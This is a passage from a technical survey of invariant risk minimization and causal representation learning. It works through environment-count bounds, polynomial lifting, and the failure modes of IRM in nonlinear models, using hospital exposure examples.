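Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, study how many environments are necessary before approximate invariance carries over to new ones. They assume that the training environments and the new one are drawn independently from the same population of linear structural models. They call a choice of inputs approximately invariant if some readout has a gradient of at most a given size in every training environment. With $d$ inputs, they prove that a number of environments proportional to $d^4/\delta$ is enough for approximate invariance to hold in a new environment with probability $1-\delta$. They also bound the number of examples needed from each environment.

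The result does not require linear general position. It covers every approximately invariant choice of inputs, so it holds whichever one the optimizer finds. The number of environments in the bound can be very large. With ten inputs ($d = 10$) and $\delta = 0.05$, $d^4/\delta$ is 200,000, before the constant factor. Parulekar and colleagues also prove a bound that does not grow with $d$ when interventions affect only a small, fixed set of variables and each of these has few direct causes.

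Without the general position assumption, the guarantee applies only to most new environments. In the earlier example, every training hospital prescribes a second drug in the same way, and IRM relies on that drug's dose. If the training hospitals are a large random sample, few hospitals in the same population are likely to prescribe it differently, so the predictor will usually work. Its risk can still be 3.5 in one of those few hospitals, or in a country with other prescribing rules.

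## Polynomial models: the same guarantee at a higher price

The guarantees of the last two sections assume that the label is a linear function of its causes. Ahuja and colleagues extend them to polynomials by treating products of inputs as additional inputs of a linear model. The linear theorem then applies once one of its conditions is changed, but it requires many more environments.

A variant of the running example shows why one might want this. Suppose that too little exposure is as harmful as too much, as with many nutrients:

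$$Y = X_1^2 + e, \qquad X_2 = aY + n$$

The average severity given $X_1$ is $X_1^2$ in every hospital, so $X_1^2$ is an invariant predictor with a risk of 1 for every $a$. No linear function of $X_1$ helps predict $Y$, because $X_1$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated.

### Turning the polynomial model into a linear one

The general model is

$$Y = \gamma^\top \zeta_p(Z_1) + \varepsilon, \qquad X = S\,(Z_1, Z_2)$$

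where $\zeta_p(Z_1)$ lists all products of up to $p$ entries of $Z_1$. Only the step from the causes to the label is nonlinear. The inputs are still a linear mixture of the latent variables, a matrix $\tilde S$ still recovers $Z_1$ from them, and the noise is still added at the end. As before, $Z_2$ may depend on $Z_1$ and $\varepsilon$ in any way.

The list of products has a compact form. The Kronecker product $A \otimes B$ of two matrices replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times the whole of $B$. For a vector $W$, $W \otimes W$ therefore contains every product of two entries of $W$. Writing $W^{\otimes i}$ for the product of $i$ copies,

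$$\zeta_p(W) = \big(W,\ W^{\otimes 2},\ \dots,\ W^{\otimes p}\big)$$

It isn't enough to replace the causes with their products, because the inputs would then no longer be a linear mixture of the new latent variables. The inputs need the same treatment, which works because of the mixed-product rule, $(A \otimes B)(C \otimes D) = (AC) \otimes (BD)$. With $Z = (Z_1, Z_2)$, the rule gives

$$(S \otimes S)(Z \otimes Z) = (SZ) \otimes (SZ) = X \otimes X$$

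The products of inputs are thus a linear function of the products of latent variables, and the same holds for higher degrees. Let $\bar X = \zeta_p(X)$ and $\bar Z = \zeta_p(Z)$ be the lifted variables, and let $\bar S$ be the matrix with $S, S^{\otimes 2}, \dots, S^{\otimes p}$ as blocks along its diagonal. Then $\bar X = \bar S \bar Z$. If $\bar{\tilde S}$ is the matrix built from $\tilde S$ in the same way, the rule also gives $\bar{\tilde S}\bar X = \zeta_p(Z_1)$. Substituting this into the equation for the label yields

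$$Y = \big(\bar{\tilde S}^\top \gamma\big)^\top \bar X + \varepsilon$$

This is the linear model with $\bar X$ as the inputs and $\bar b^* = \bar{\tilde S}^\top\gamma$ as the causal weights. The other assumptions still hold, because bounded variables have bounded products and noise that is independent of the causes is also independent of their products. Noise that is only uncorrelated with the causes would not be enough, since it could still be correlated with their squares.

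### A case with two inputs

Suppose again that the hospital's records contain only the sum $U = X_1 + X_2$ and the difference $V = X_1 - X_2$. For $p = 2$, the lifted inputs are

$$\bar X = (U,\ V,\ U^2,\ UV,\ VU,\ V^2)$$

We can check directly that the lifted mixing is linear:

$$U^2 = X_1^2 + 2X_1X_2 + X_2^2, \qquad UV = X_1^2 - X_2^2, \qquad V^2 = X_1^2 - 2X_1X_2 + X_2^2$$

The exposure is the average of the two columns, so $\tilde S = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $\tilde S \otimes \tilde S = (\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. The label depends only on the square of the exposure, so the causal weights are $\bar b^* = (0, 0, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. They give the prediction

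$$\tfrac14\big(U^2 + 2UV + V^2\big) = \Big(\frac{U+V}{2}\Big)^2 = X_1^2$$

All six lifted inputs contain the dose, but it cancels in this combination.

### Repeated products break the eigenvalue condition

The list above contains both $UV$ and $VU$, which are always equal. This duplication invalidates the guarantee as Ahuja and colleagues state it.

The finite-sample theorem puts a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $Q(b)Q(b)^\top$, where the columns of $Q(b)$ are the vectors $g_k(b)$. Because $UV$ and $VU$ have the same average product with the error, their entries in these vectors are equal in every hospital. The vectors therefore cannot span all six dimensions, however many hospitals there are, and the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The same happens with two or more inputs and any $p \ge 2$, so the polynomial theorem as written does not cover any such model.

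The theorem's conclusion that the estimated weights are close to $\bar b^*$ would also fail. Weights of $\tfrac12$ on $UV$ and 0 on $VU$ give the same predictions as $\tfrac14$ on each, so no amount of data can distinguish the two.

The remedy is to keep one copy of each product and give it the combined weight of all its copies. In the example, this leaves five features, $(U, V, U^2, UV, V^2)$, with causal weights $(0, 0, \tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$. The three equations above show that the mixing stays linear, so the linear theorem applies to these five features.

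Some data contain further duplicates. An input coded as 0 or 1, such as the patient's sex, equals its own square, so the square must also be removed. In general, the condition can hold only if no combination of the remaining features is always zero.

Removing duplicates makes the condition possible to satisfy but does not guarantee it. The running example fails the condition, as it did in the linear version, because at twice the causal weights the vectors $g_k$ span only three of the five dimensions, however many hospitals there are.

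### The number of environments

With $d$ inputs, the number of distinct products of degree 1 to $p$ is

$$\binom{d+p}{p} - 1$$

The linear theorem with $r = 1$ requires twice as many environments as there are features. The table gives the numbers for ten inputs.

| Degree $p$ | Distinct features | Features that contain one given input | Sufficient number of environments | The same, counting repeated products |
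|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 65 | 11 | 130 | 220 |
| 3 | 285 | 66 | 570 | 2,220 |

Ahuja and colleagues count repeated products and conclude that the required number of environments grows with $d^p$. Counting only distinct products reduces this number by a factor of up to about $p!$, but the number still grows at the same rate. Few studies have data from 130 hospitals, and even fewer have data from 570.

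Representations of higher rank need fewer environments here too. If five of the ten latent variables are causes, a representation that keeps all their products has rank 5, 20 and 55 for degrees 1, 2 and 3, and needs 8, 49 and 236 environments respectively.

Another difficulty, shown in the third column of the table, is that a spurious input has more weights in a polynomial model. If one of ten inputs is spurious, it has one weight in a linear model but 11 in a model of degree 2, where it also appears in its square and in its products with the nine other inputs. Each additional weight is another way to construct a predictor that is invariant across the training environments by coincidence.

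This happens in the running example with $a = 1$ and $a = 2$. In the linear version, the false predictor and the right one had the same average training risk. In the quadratic version, the predictor

$$0.925\,X_1^2 + 0.163\,X_2 - 0.010\,X_2^2$$

passes the IRM test in both hospitals (up to rounding) and has risks of 0.76 and 0.65. The right predictor has a risk of 1 in both, so IRM does not return it. At $a = -2$, the false predictor has a risk of 3.23.

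As in the linear case, the theorem often requires more environments than necessary. It requires ten hospitals for the five features of the example, but five with different values of $a$ are enough. A predictor $f$ passes the test if $\mathbb{E}_a[f^2] = \mathbb{E}_a[fY]$. The difference between the two sides is a polynomial in $a$ of degree at most 4, so if it is zero for five values of $a$, it is zero for every $a$. But if $f$ uses the dose, the left side grows faster than the right as $a$ increases, so a predictor that passes cannot use the dose. Of the predictors that pass, $X_1^2$ has the lowest risk. By the same argument, $2p+1$ values of $a$ are enough for degree $p$.

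Arjovsky and colleagues also call their own requirement pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suggest that more flexible readouts would rule out more false predictors with the same number of environments. The polynomial theorem has no comparable evidence, because Ahuja and colleagues used only linear models in their regressions.

Other methods may need fewer environments. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) study a variant of the classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues and prove that ERM and IRM both fail unless the number of environments grows in proportion to the number of spurious features. Their own algorithm, which matches the distribution of features across environments, needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. If this carried over to products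 of features, raising the degree would require few extra environments. But the original model has normally distributed features, and products of normal variables are not normal, so the result would need a new proof.

An analyst who knows which products matter can also leave the others out. If the inputs are the causal variables themselves and only squares are needed, ten inputs give 20 features, which require 40 environments instead of 130. This does not work when the inputs are mixtures, because the square of one latent variable then involves products of different inputs.

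### Are lifted environments diverse enough?

For the linear model, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that covariance matrices violating general position have measure zero. This result does not automatically carry over to polynomial models. With two inputs and $p = 2$, and with duplicate terms removed from $\bar X$, the matrix $\mathbb{E}_k[\bar X \bar X^\top]$ has 15 entries on and above the diagonal but at most 12 distinct values. For example, the entry for $X_1^2$ and $X_2^2$ equals the entry for $X_1X_2$ and itself, because both are the average of $X_1^2X_2^2$. Matrices with these equalities have measure zero among all symmetric matrices, so the theorem could hold even if every one of them violated general position.

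We can adapt the proof by letting the 12 averages vary freely instead of the 15 entries. Its main step requires that small changes in these averages can move $g_k(b)$ in any direction, for every $b \ne \bar b^*$. This is true because the product of two nonzero polynomials is never zero. Environments with unrelated averages are therefore almost always in general position.

Real environments rarely differ so freely. If the inputs are normal with mean zero, the two variances and the covariance determine all 12 averages. In the running example, the single number $a$ determines them all. The analyst should therefore calculate the vectors $g_k(b)$ from the data, or search for false solutions as in the linear case, rather than rely on the result about measure zero.

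### The amount of data

The sample bound keeps its form, but the quantities in it grow. If each weight can take ten values, there are $10^{10}$ candidates at degree 1, which has ten features, and $10^{65}$ at degree 2, which has 65. With $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm in the bound is then almost six times as large at degree 2.

The bound on the derivative, $L'$, is raised to the fourth power and can grow much more. If the input vector has length up to 10, the vector of its second-degree products has length up to 100. Rescaling the inputs before multiplying them avoids most of this increase.

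### When the assumed degree is too low

If the label depends on the square of the exposure and the analyst fits a straight line, the best line depends on which exposures are common. If $X_1$ has mean $\mu$ and variance 1 in some hospital, the best line for $Y = X_1^2 + e$ has slope $2\mu$, which is 0 when $\mu = 0$ and 2 when $\mu = 1$. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) therefore defines the best approximation of a misspecified model relative to the inputs of the target population.

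The slopes differ even though the exposure affects severity in the same way everywhere and no variable is spurious. Methods such as the one in *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) assume that the average label given the causal inputs is the same linear function in every environment. A curved relationship violates this assumption even if the curve is the same in every environment. An analyst who sees different slopes might therefore wrongly suspect a confounder.

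*Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data* (2019) separates the two cases with a definition. A model is correctly specified if its errors average to zero for given inputs under every distribution of the inputs. The same coefficients are then best in all populations that differ only in the distribution of their inputs. In the example, if the regression includes $X_1^2$, the coefficient of $X_1^2$ is 1 and the coefficient of $X_1$ is 0 in every hospital. If a confounder caused the disagreement, adding powers of the exposure would generally not remove it.

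IRM can discard a cause when the polynomial's degree is too low. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example $Y = X^2$ with $X$ normal and centred at zero, where the only invariant linear predictor is 0. They recommend using cross-validation to reduce the penalty in such cases, which moves IRM back towards ERM.

With a spurious feature and few environments, the result can be worse than a useless predictor. Suppose we use only $X_1$ and $X_2$, without products, in the hospitals $a = 1$ and $a = 2$. Both $0.88X_1 + 0.33X_2$ and $-0.88X_1 + 0.33X_2$ pass the test in both hospitals. The exposure $X_1$ has no linear relationship with severity, so the sign of its coefficient does not matter. It only adds noise, in exactly the amount that gives the prediction the right scale in both hospitals. The table compares this predictor with the others.

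| Predictor | $a=-2$ | $a=-1$ | $a=1$ | $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $0.925X_1^2 + 0.163X_2 - 0.010X_2^2$ | 3.23 | 1.70 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| $0.88X_1 + 0.33X_2$ | 12 | 8 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Always 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A third value of $a$ rules out the false linear predictors and leaves only the predictor 0. If we also allow a constant term, IRM predicts the average severity of 1 for every patient, with a risk of 3. Adding more hospitals does not help, because the model has no squared term.

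A polynomial whose degree is too high can still represent the right predictor by giving the unnecessary products a weight of 0, but identifying that predictor requires more environments. The analyst therefore has to choose between a model that may be too simple and one whose weights the available environments cannot determine.

When the causal variables are observed, the method in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* does not require choosing a polynomial degree. It represents the distribution of the label given a subset of inputs as an operator on a space of functions, and uses a single norm to measure how much this operator differs between environments. It needs no parametric model of the label, but because it compares subsets of the inputs, it cannot undo a mixture such as $U$ and $V$.

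## Nonlinear models: where the guarantees stop

The last three sections assumed that the inputs are weighted sums of the latent variables. This is rarely true of images, where the brightness of a pixel is a nonlinear function of the patient's anatomy, the treatment and the scanner. When the mixing map is nonlinear, the theorems above no longer apply, and their conclusions can be false for flexible models such as neural networks. Some guarantees exist for nonlinear models, but each rests on assumptions that are hard to check.

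### Why adding products of inputs no longer works

The polynomial argument worked because products of linear mixtures are linear mixtures of products. Suppose instead that a measuring device distorts the exposure, so that the records contain $U = X_1 + X_1^3$. This function is increasing, so $U$ determines $X_1$, but no polynomial in $U$ equals $X_1$, because a polynomial of degree $m$ in $U$ has degree $3m$ in $X_1$, and $3m$ is never 1. The list of features therefore never contains the right predictor, however many products we add. Higher degrees approximate it better, but the theorem requires two environments per feature, so the number of environments needed grows without limit.

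A neural network can represent the inverse of such a distortion. It can also follow one rule on the training data and another elsewhere. A polynomial cannot do this, because if it equals $X_1$ on some small region, it equals $X_1$ everywhere.

Take the variant of the running example in which each hospital adds a constant to the dose, so that $X_2 = Y + n + \delta$, and suppose $\delta$ is at most 1 in size in training. Consider the predictor

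$$f(X) = \begin{cases} X_1 & \text{if } |X_2| \le 10 \\ (X_1 + X_2)/2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The dose has a standard deviation of 1.73, so at most about one training patient in ten million has a dose beyond 10. On any realistic training dataset, $f$ is indistinguishable from the invariant predictor $X_1$. In a new hospital with $\delta = 20$, nearly every dose is above 10, and the risk of $f$ is about 100.5, compared with 1 for $X_1$.

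### A false predictor in many dimensions

In one dimension, the dose had to shift by more than 11 standard deviations, but a much smaller shift is enough when there are many spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for their classification model, in which the spurious features $z_e$ have mean $y\mu_k$ in environment $k$. The inputs are now $f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ can be any function that maps different sets of features to different inputs. Here every feature has variance 1, and $d_e$ is again the number of spurious features.

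The construction draws a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon > 1$, around each of $\mu_k$ and $-\mu_k$ for every training environment. The spurious features of a typical image lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from their mean, so the balls contain almost all the training data. The representation outputs only the invariant features $z_c$ inside the balls, and both $z_c$ and $z_e$ outside them. The readout uses the weights that ERM would give to all the features. The resulting predictor is the right one inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them.

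The share of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\, d_e \min\{\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\}\right)$$

The false predictor's IRM penalty is proportional to $p^2$. If the ERM weights do better than the right predictor on the few images outside the balls, they lower the loss by an amount proportional to $p$. The false predictor then has the lower penalized loss unless the penalty weight $\lambda$ is at least of order $1/p$.

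In a new environment, let the mean of the spurious features be at least $(\sqrt\epsilon + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from the centre of every ball. Each ball then lies beyond a plane at distance $\delta\sqrt{d_e}$ from the new mean, so it contains at most the share of a normal distribution that lies more than $\delta\sqrt{d_e}$ standard deviations out on one side. (The theorem states a looser bound, but its proof gives this one.)

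For example, suppose there are 100 spurious features and five training hospitals, and $\epsilon = 2$. Fewer than four training images in a million fall outside the ten balls. If the new mean is 17.1 away from every centre, each ball contains at most 0.135% of the new images, so the predictor acts like ERM on at least 98.6% of them. Moving each of the 100 features by 1.7 standard deviations produces a shift of this size.

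If the new mean also points far enough in the opposite direction to the training means, and ERM's weights work reasonably well in each training environment, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus the share of images inside the balls. The reversed association has to be strong enough to put the spurious features outside the balls. Reversing the associations of one training hospital is not enough, because sick patients would then have the spurious features of that hospital's healthy patients, which lie inside a ball, where the predictor does not use them.

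Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM and related methods such as V-REx do not fundamentally improve on ERM for nonlinear models. This conclusion goes further than their theorem, which shows that the objective cannot rule out a bad predictor. The right predictor also satisfies the objective, and which of the two training returns depends on the network and the optimizer, neither of which the theorem covers. Kamath and colleagues attribute the example to training environments that barely overlap, but the construction also works when they overlap heavily, as long as the new environment lies apart from them.

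### Two binary inputs and the gradient penalty

This example involved inputs that rarely occur in training. Kamath and colleagues found a failure that occurs without rare inputs, in a simplified version of coloured MNIST. The label $Y$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. In every environment, the shape $X_1$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.9 and $-Y$ otherwise. The colour $X_2$ equals $-Y$ with probability $\beta_k$ and $Y$ otherwise, where $\beta_k$ varies between environments.

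Let $r_k = 1 - 2\beta_k$ be the average of $X_2Y$. The predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ passes the gradient test in environment $k$ if

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 1.6\,r_k\,w_1w_2 = 0.8\,w_1 + r_k\,w_2$$

Subtracting this equation for two environments leaves $1.6\,w_1w_2 = w_2$, so either $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 0.625$. The first case gives the zero predictor and the right predictor, $0.8X_1$. In the second case, the terms with $r_k$ cancel, leaving $w_2^2 = 0.5 - 0.625^2$, so $w_2 = \pm 0.331$. Kamath and colleagues credit this calculation to Léon Bottou, who co-wrote the IRM paper.

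The table gives the squared error for training environments with $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and for a new environment with $\beta = 0.9$.

| Predictor | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: $0.69X_1 + 0.25X_2$ | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Right predictor: $0.8X_1$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| False predictor: $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$ | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

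(The paper halves the squared error. It prints 0.28 for ERM in the new environment, but the weights it gives lead to 0.30.)

With a very large penalty weight, IRMv1 selects the false predictor over the right one as long as the average $\beta$ in training is below about 0.29. The false predictor relies on the colour more than ERM does. In the running example, a third hospital ruled out the false predictor, but more environments do not help here, because $r_k$ has dropped out of the equation and the false predictor satisfies it for every $\beta$.

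The gradient penalty is at fault here, not the idea of invariance. The false predictor takes a different value for each of the four possible input pairs, so full invariance would require the average label for each pair to be the same in every environment. For $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$, this average is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.5 in the second. An unrestricted readout could exploit the difference, but the gradient only measures whether rescaling all the predictions would help.

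The damage is also limited. Since 0.625 is larger than 0.331, the sign of the prediction always matches $X_1$, so the false predictor is wrong only in its confidence and misclassifies 10% of examples in every environment, as the right one does. False predictors of this form exist only when the shape matches the label more than 85.4% or less than 14.6% of the time. In the original coloured MNIST it matches 75% of the time, so success on that benchmark doesn't show that a method avoids this failure.

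Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks with IRMv1, which clearly beat ERM on the original benchmark. With the noise levels in the table, the two methods had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was more visible in a network that processed colour separately from shape.

### More than one invariant predictor

Replacing the gradient penalty with the full invariance condition leaves some problems unsolved. In another example from the same paper, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$. $X_1$ is uniformly distributed. $X_2$ is 0 with probability $\tfrac13 + 2\theta$ and otherwise equally likely to be $-1$ or $1$, where $\theta$ varies between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$. The label is $-1$ or $1$. For every $\theta$, its average is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone, so $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are both fully invariant predictors, but no predictor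 that uses both inputs is fully invariant.

The squared error is 0.94 for $0.3X_1$ and $0.94 + 0.18\,\theta$ for $0.3X_2$. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects $0.3X_2$. As $\theta$ approaches $\tfrac13$, the error of this predictor approaches 1, which is no better than always predicting 0.

The worst-case theorem shows which predictor to choose. When $\theta$ is close to $\tfrac13$, $X_2$ is almost always 0 and adds nothing to $X_1$, so this is nearly an uninformative environment for $X_1$. No possible environment is nearly uninformative for $X_2$. An analyst who finds several invariant predictors therefore has to ask in which environments the remaining inputs could become useless, which can't be determined from training losses.

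Kamath and colleagues also study when invariance in training carries over to new environments. They consider inputs and labels with finitely many values, and environments determined by a parameter. If every probability is an analytic function of this parameter, meaning that its values on any small interval determine it everywhere, then almost any two training environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across all environments. Continuity alone is not enough. For instance, as the parameter increases, $\beta$ might change at first while the reliability of $X_1$ stays fixed, and then the reliability of $X_1$ might change while $\beta$ stays fixed. Training environments from the first range alone would not show that the reliability of $X_1$ can change.

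The restriction to finitely many inputs matters too. In the running example, the distributions vary smoothly with $a$, yet $(-0.5, 0.5)$ is fully invariant only for the hospitals with $a = 1$ and $a = 2$. For continuous inputs, the paper's proof requires a continuum of training environments.

### When the causes determine the label

The two-bit example had noisy labels, but many image datasets have almost no label noise because annotators label what they see. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that having so little label noise can make classification harder than regression.

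Suppose people fall ill exactly when their exposure exceeds a threshold, and every exposure in the training data is either below 1 or above 2. The threshold could be anywhere between 1 and 2. Any algorithm has to classify a patient with an exposure of 1.5 as sick or healthy, but the training data fit the opposite answer equally well. The algorithm could therefore be wrong about every patient at a new hospital where all exposures are close to 1.5. In linear regression without noise, by contrast, two different exposures determine the whole line, including the part between 1 and 2.

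The paper proves this for a model where the label depends on which side of a plane the causal features lie on, and noise flips the label with probability $q < \tfrac12$. If the causal features in training are bounded and leave a gap around the plane, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the best possible error rate, $q$, in every new environment. A guarantee requires support overlap for the causal features, meaning that every value they can take in a new environment is also possible in some training environment.

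A classifier can also pass the invariance test while relying on a spurious feature. Let $X_1$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $Y = X_1$, and let $X_2$ equal $X_1$ with probability 0.9 and $1 - X_1$ otherwise. The classifier that predicts 1 when $X_1 + 0.5X_2 > 0.75$ is correct for all four combinations of inputs, so its error rate is zero in every training environment and it passes the invariance test for error rates. If $X_2$ is 3 in a new environment, it predicts 1 regardless of $X_1$. Adding more training environments of the same kind does not rule out this classifier.

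Ahuja and colleagues prove that if every combination of causal and spurious values in new environments also occurs in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, even if they use the spurious features. Both methods fail when the spurious features can take values outside their training range.

### What the information bottleneck adds

The paper adds an information bottleneck to deal with spurious features outside their range. Among the predictors that pass the invariance test and have a low enough error, it chooses the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how varied the output is. In the example, $X_1 + 0.5X_2$ takes four values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits. $X_1$ takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. $X_2$ alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, but it misclassifies 10% of the training data.

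Entropy is difficult to optimize, so in practice the paper penalizes the variance of the output instead. To see the effect, code the inputs and the label as $-1$ and $1$, and use the predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ with the exponential loss, $e^{-Yf(X)}$. The prediction times the label is $s = w_1 + w_2$ when the inputs agree and $t = w_1 - w_2$ when they disagree. With a variance penalty of weight $\nu$, the objective is

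$$0.9\,\big(e^{-s} + \nu s^2\big) + 0.1\,\big(e^{-t} + \nu t^2\big)$$

Both brackets contain the same function, so $s$ and $t$ settle at the same value and $w_2 = 0$. Without the penalty, $s$ and $t$ grow without bound. Gradient descent in continuous time from zero weights gives $e^s = 1 + 1.8\,\tau$ and $e^t = 1 + 0.2\,\tau$ after training time $\tau$. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ shrinks towards zero only in proportion to $1/\log\tau$, and is still 0.08 at $\tau = 10^6$.

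The bottleneck cannot make up for values of the causal features that are missing from the training data, because the impossibility result applies to every algorithm. Without the invariance test, it can also choose the wrong features. Suppose the label depends on whether two binary causes differ, and noise sometimes flips it. A single spurious feature that follows the label more closely in training has lower entropy and lower error than the two causes together. The invariance test rejects this feature because its reliability changes between environments.

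The guarantee for the combined method in this setting assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the causal ones plus bounded noise, and that we know the label noise $q$, which sets the permitted error. In a synthetic task with three training environments where the causes determine the label, Ahuja and colleagues found error rates of 42% for ERM and 45% for IRM, but 0% for both ERM with a bottleneck and the combined method. With six environments, ERM with a bottleneck had 2% error, but the combined method had 43%. In theory, the combined method is the one to use when we do not know whether the causes determine the label, so its sensitivity to tuning is a serious weakness.

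### When IRM attains the worst-case optimum

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that IRM can find the ideal predictor without any assumption of linearity. They split the inputs into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contain every distribution in which the label has a given distribution conditional on $X_1$. Representations and readouts can be any continuous functions, and invariance refers to the whole distribution of the label given the representation. For squared error, every solution of IRM is ideal under four conditions:

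- Every representation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments.
- The training environments together cover all values of $X_1$.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as $X_1$.
- The label has a density given $X_1$, and it varies continuously.

The main step of the proof shows that a continuous representation invariant in all environments can depend only on $X_1$. If it also depended on $X_2$, one could construct an environment where $X_2$ follows the label, and the representation would be more informative about the label there than elsewhere.

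The analyst can choose the dimension, and the fourth condition is mild. The first condition is the difficult one, because it assumes what the previous sections were meant to establish. It fails in the earlier example where every training hospital prescribes a second drug the same way. The exposure and the dose of that drug together form a representation that is invariant in training, but not in a hospital with other prescribing habits. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has found assumptions that guarantee the first condition in their setting. They also assume that IRM's optimization problem has been solved exactly, so the theorem does not cover IRMv1.

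A second theorem covers the cross-entropy loss. It replaces the fourth condition with the requirement that at least two labels are possible for every value of $X_1$. This excludes cases where the causes determine the label.

### Recovering the latent variables

Another strategy is to undo the mixing and then look for the causes of the label among the recovered variables. This is impossible without further assumptions, as *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) recalls. For example, if two latent variables are independent and standard normal, rotating them gives two other variables with the same joint distribution, so one cannot tell from the inputs alone which pair produced them. Differences between environments can supply the missing information.

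*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method with three steps. First, a generative model called a variational autoencoder infers the latent variables from the inputs, the label and the environment. Independence tests then identify the causes of the label. Two causes become more dependent once we condition on the label, because if one does not explain the label, the other probably does. Finally, the method fits a predictor on the causes alone.

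With unlimited data, the method recovers the latent variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each, and its predictor is ideal. These results depend on many assumptions. There must be no unobserved confounders, and the distribution of the latent variables given the label and the environment must belong to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distributions. If $k$ statistics describe this distribution, the theorem requires at least $k+1$ sufficiently different combinations of label and environment. Each latent variable needs at least two statistics, so with ten latent variables and a binary label, the theorem requires at least 11 environments.

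In a simulation with nonlinear mixing, the label equalled $X_1$, and the noise in its effect $X_2$ was far greater in the test environment than in training. The label had variance 1, so always predicting 0 would give a squared error of 1. The error was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for the new method. Lu and colleagues present this as a clear gain, but all three methods did much worse than always predicting 0. With linear mixing, ERM and IRM had errors of 0, while the new method's error was 1.01, again no better than a constant prediction.

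*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati et al., 2024) shows that many results of this kind have the same structure. A block of latent variables has a known property, such as its distribution, that stays the same across environments. If a smooth encoder preserves this property and all the information in the block, its output is the true block up to a smooth invertible transformation. This is enough for prediction because a flexible readout can absorb the transformation. The latent variables that change between environments cannot, in general, be recovered.

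The theorem assumes that any function that also depends on the other latent variables breaks the shared property. Two environments may not satisfy this assumption. In the running example, $X_1$ has the same distribution in every hospital, but $X_2 - 3X_1$ also has the same distribution for $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, since it is normal with variance 6 in both.

The shared property does not need a causal interpretation. Yao and colleagues simulated three latent variables and changed the distribution of the middle one in a way that no real intervention could, by cutting its links to both its cause and its effect. The encoder still recovered the two unchanged variables well ($R^2$ of 0.86 and 0.87) but barely recovered the changed one (0.07).

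### Learning the structural model from three environments

If the observed variables are themselves the causal variables, a few environments may be enough to determine the causal graph and the equations, even when all the equations are nonlinear. Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that one base environment and two others determine both, up to trivial ambiguities.

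For two variables, let $X_1 = S_1$ and $X_2 = F(X_1, S_2)$, where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent noise terms whose distributions change between environments. Given $X_1$, the value of $X_2$ must determine $S_2$. If $p_k$ is the density of the data in environment $k$ and $r_k$ the density of $S_2$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\log\frac{p_0(x_1,x_2)}{p_k(x_1,x_2)} = \frac{\partial s_2}{\partial x_2}\cdot\frac{d}{ds_2}\log\frac{r_0(s_2)}{r_k(s_2)}$$

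The factor $\partial s_2/\partial x_2$ comes from the structural equation, so it is the same in every environment. Dividing the expression for $k = 1$ by the one for $k = 2$ cancels it and leaves a function of $S_2$ alone, which is independent of $X_1$. The corresponding ratio for the cause $X_1$ generally depends on both noise terms, and therefore on $X_2$. Testing whether each ratio is independent of the other variable therefore shows which variable is the effect.

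The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that every noise term changes between environments, and that every equation stays the same. IRM does not need the last assumption, which the running example violates because the equation for the dose changes with $a$. The method also cannot work directly from pixels, and its experiments use only synthetic data.

### Hidden confounders in nonlinear models

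None of these recovery methods allows a hidden confounder that influences both the exposure and the label. Econometricians often handle this case with a control function, which uses an observed source of variation to construct a substitute for the confounder. Suppose that

$$X_1 = A + H + U, \qquad Y = g(X_1) + H + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is observed, $H$ is hidden, and $H$, $U$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent standard normal variables that are also independent of $A$. Subtracting $A$ from the exposure leaves $V = H + U$, and the average of $H$ given $V$ is $V/2$. The average label given $X_1$ and $V$ is therefore $g(X_1) + V/2$, so a regression on both can separate $g$ from the confounding even when $g$ is nonlinear.

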